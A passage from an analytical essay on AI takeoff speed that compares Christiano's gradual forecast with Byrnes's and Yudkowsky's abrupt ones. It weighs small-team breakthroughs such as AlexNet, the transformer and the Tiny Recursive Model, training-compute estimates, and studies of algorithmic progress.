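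Another reader asked whether learning the strategy game StarCraft by self-play would need a major new insight. Christiano expected adjustments to existing methods to be enough. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's highest league using mostly known techniques, although it started by imitating human players rather than learning from self-play alone.

The reader who had asked Christiano for examples came away thinking that intelligence requires getting many small things right rather than one big thing. This resembles Hanson's view, but Christiano guessed that only 20 people would be needed to find those small things. Cheap computation lets a small team test many ideas quickly, so finding many necessary improvements doesn't always require a large workforce. His estimate leaves out the enormous amount of work that went into the chips, software and data available in 2017.

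### Byrnes's forecast

Byrnes makes a stronger claim about small groups in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of learning algorithm that works like the brain's. Once that algorithm does anything clearly impressive, he thinks researchers will need only 0 to 30 more person-years to build a system that learns much better and faster than people in essentially every field. By his account, the scenario *AI 2027*, which expects progress to come through language models, allows millions of person-years for the same step.

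He also expects training to need very little hardware. His guess is that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from random starting weights, and then run it at human speed. He puts the computation at less than a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth would be:

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 1,000 = 2 × 10²² FLOP

At the 2025 price of about $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ FLOP, this would cost around $13,000, but a single card performing 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take more than six years. Byrnes says training on one card might take many months, but that would require a faster card or a smaller run. He expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips instead, and training to take perhaps a couple of weeks. If those chips performed 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in total, they would take about two months.

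Byrnes expects the remaining work to be small mainly because he believes intelligence has a simple core. He also thinks a brain-like system, unlike a language model, couldn't get most of its ability by imitating human text, so most of the difficulty would come before it was useful at all. He compares such a system to DeepMind's AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player and very little more to go far beyond it.

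After that, its builders could give it more artificial neurons, run it faster or make many copies. If they got stuck, they could consult the existing papers on the details of the brain, which Byrnes estimates at 100,000. He thinks researchers could integrate those details quickly once they understood the broad outline. He therefore thinks it would take at most two years to get from a system that seems irrelevant to superintelligence, and doesn't rule out it happening in a single training run.

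Byrnes thinks the new approach is probably 5 to 25 years away and stresses that nobody knows. He counts the remaining work from the point when a new system first seems impressive, and that point could move. To impress anyone, the system has to do something that language models can't, which gets harder as language models improve. If the system has to be close to human ability by then, little work will remain, almost by definition. The estimate of 30 person-years for that remaining work could then be correct even if the whole discovery took thousands.

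### Whether a better approach would arrive gradually

Christiano disagrees with such forecasts and expects steadier progress. World output now doubles about every 25 years. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects it to double within four years before it first doubles within one, as weaker AI systems come into use before stronger ones. He still gives about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, in which AI improves too suddenly for the four-year doubling to come first.

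A related objection is that if a much better approach existed, someone would already have found it, given how much money it would make. Byrnes concedes that such late discoveries are rare, but gives examples including wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and Pearl's framework for causality. These are good evidence that people can overlook a simple idea for years, but much weaker evidence that its effects arrive suddenly. Bitcoin came out in 2009 and was still worth so little in May 2010 that a buyer paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas.

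A technology can arrive abruptly without coming from a small team. Yudkowsky's favourite example of an abrupt change is the atomic bomb, which had no slightly weaker version that did part of the job, but the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people.

One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* applied Christiano's argument to Byrnes's forecast in more detail. The first version of a new algorithm would probably be inefficient, so someone with a large cluster could make it work long before anyone could train it on a gaming card. If the final version needed 2 × 10²² FLOP, a version 1,000 times less efficient would need as much compute as GPT-4, which large companies can already afford. The reader expected this less efficient version to automate much of AI research more than a year before superintelligence became possible on one card. Developers could also combine the new method with language models,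 which would make the transition more gradual.

The same reader pointed out that someone could explain the core of a modern language model in about 30 pages, but developers still needed years to reach today's performance. Byrnes replied that there has to be some bottleneck that slows progress after a system becomes impressive, and he couldn't see what it would be for a brain-like system. The reader answered that it would be efficiency, which researchers would have to improve step by step.

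AlphaGo Zero gives a rough idea of how fast a system can pass through the human range. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from about the level of the thousandth-best human Go player to somewhat above the best, with less than three times as much total computation. One reader thought this made progress look too fast, since the final version used a larger network and trained for longer. Allowing for that, going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take perhaps 30 to 300 times as much computation. An increase of that size would be a serious obstacle for someone with a single graphics card, but not for a company with a large data centre.

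Another objection is that natural selection works in small steps, so each innovation in the brain should have been useful when it appeared. If there were 20 such innovations, engineers who found only a few should already have something worthwhile, and would then need a long time to find the rest. A different reader replied that engineers might copy the parts in a different order from the one in which they evolved. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place, even though the original inventors improved it gradually.

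That reply is reasonable if researchers copy the brain, but less convincing if they develop the algorithm by experiment, because they need to see improvements along the way to know their approach is working.

One reader also disputed Byrnes's claim about a single graphics card, arguing that it should not rest on a count of arithmetic operations. The brain has an enormous number of connections, many of them over long distances, while graphics cards often spend their time waiting for data from memory. If intelligence needs that pattern of connections, a card could perform enough operations and still be too slow. Byrnes could answer that an algorithm may not need the brain's wiring, as with the simpler replacements he proposes for other circuits, but nobody can check either claim until someone has the algorithm.

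### Small teams and large ones

Two of the most important advances behind current AI came from small groups with modest hardware. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two gaming graphics cards to train AlexNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs. In the field's main annual competition, the right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. In 2017, eight researchers introduced the transformer in "Attention Is All You Need", training their main models on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that none of the paper's experiments had used more than 64 processors.

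| System | People credited | Hardware for training | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 3 | 2 gaming cards for 5–6 days | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Larger transformer (2017) | 8 | 8 processors for 3.5 days | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| OpenAI's first GPT (2018) | 4 | 8 processors for a month | 8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) | More than 500 | Up to 16,000 processors | 4 × 10²⁵ |

Large teams built the most capable systems from designs that small teams had found. Training Llama 3.1, for example, took more than a million times as much computation as training the larger of the original transformers. Its builders mostly kept the basic design but had to solve different problems, such as preparing trillions of words of text and keeping thousands of processors working together.

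The small teams also relied on other people's work. AlexNet was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that nearly 49,000 online workers helped label. AlexNet's main ingredients, convolution and backpropagation, dated from the 1980s. Its success therefore fits Hanson's claim that progress comes from running old methods on better hardware. But it also fits Yudkowsky's picture fairly well, because three people with gaming cards suddenly beat the rest of their field. The transformer was more original, though it too combined existing parts, including attention, which other researchers had already used for translation.

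More recent work suggests that small groups can still make striking advances on narrow problems. ARC Prize's first two tests are made up of puzzles. The player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In 2025 the company Sapient Intelligence published a network with only 27 million weights that did well on the first test. It had two linked parts, one slow and one fast, which its designers based loosely on the brain.

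ARC Prize tested a network with a brain-like structure on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32%, and then investigated why it worked. The structure mattered little, since an ordinary transformer of the same size did nearly as well. Most of the benefit came from letting the network revise its answer repeatedly and from training it on the example grids of the puzzles it would have to solve.

Later that year Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, simplified the approach. Her Tiny Recursive Model uses a single network, with only 7 million weights, to improve its answer repeatedly. She reported scores of 45% on the first test and 8% on the harder second one, better than many large language models at the time. Training took about three days on four data-centre processors.

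One person could therefore find a better method for these puzzles with very little hardware. But the model can do only the kind of puzzle it trained on, and it can't read a sentence. It is good evidence that some useful ideas can still be found at small scale, but only weak evidence that one person could find a general intelligence the same way. In ARC Prize's analysis, the part that Sapient's designers took from neuroscience was not the part that helped, which is a reason for caution about looking to the brain for the secret of intelligence.

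### Large and small steps in algorithmic progress

Researchers estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, which would mean halving it about every nine months. One explanation was a long series of modest improvements. For example, 25 changes that each made training 20% more efficient would together give a 95-fold gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues later tried to measure how much each improvement had contributed.

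Gundlach's team removed important innovations from small models to see how much worse the models became. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold improvement. From other published work, they estimated that the remaining innovations added less than another tenfold, so the total improvement was less than a hundredfold.

They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew as both received more computation. By extending these trends to the largest models, the researchers could explain a 6,930-fold improvement, most of it from the change to transformers.

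If this is right, one large step mattered more than all the small ones, as Yudkowsky would expect. But the step was large only for people with a great deal of computation, which is closer to Hanson's view. A small team might find such a design but lack the computation to see how good it was. The result also depends on extending trends well beyond the sizes the researchers tested, and nobody has trained an LSTM with as much computation as the largest transformers.

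Byrnes takes a similar view of the long list of small improvements. In a note he added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he calls the usual story about them somewhat misleading. He argues that to the extent it is true, it is true because language models depend on huge amounts of data and computation, and a brain-like algorithm wouldn't. This is a fair reason not to assume that a new algorithm would need the same long period of refinement, but it isn't a reason to expect a short one.

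Some small companies are now pursuing new learning principles. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and told Patel that it had raised $3 billion and had enough computation to test its ideas. That money could pay for 15,000 training runs at $200,000 each, far more than a basement project could afford. When he spoke in November 2025, the company had not released a product or published the ideas it was testing. Yann LeCun left Meta to start a company that builds models of the physical world instead of relying mainly on text. Investors' confidence in such researchers is weak evidence that their ideas will work. The clearest published results from small teams, such as the Tiny Recursive Model, cover only narrow tasks, while the strong results on unfamiliar games came from GPT-6 Astra, built by one of the largest companies.

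### How abrupt and how concentrated

If Christiano is right, people will see increasingly powerful systems before the most dangerous ones arrive, so governments and companies will have time to test them and respond. The disadvantage, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, is that many competing companies and governments would shape the outcome and none would control it. After a sudden breakthrough, whoever built the first system might decide how to use it, but safety researchers would have had to prepare without anything similar to test.

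Byrnes forecasts that AI of this kind will arrive abruptly and be cheap to train. The low cost would let a small group succeed without attracting investors or building a data centre large enough for outsiders to notice. But he also expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train such a system once they know the algorithm, so the first group would keep its lead only if it kept the method secret or moved very quickly.

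Hanson had identified the same two influences in 2008, arguing in Hanson and Yudkowsky that competitors differ more when quality depends on a few crucial choices and less when they can learn from one another's work. Yudkowsky thought a team might keep a secret for two years, which he called difficult but hardly unheard of.

Expensive training would favour large companies even if a small team had the original idea, though not necessarily the company where that team worked. Google employees developed the transformer and published it in June 2017, and a year later OpenAI used it to build the first GPT.
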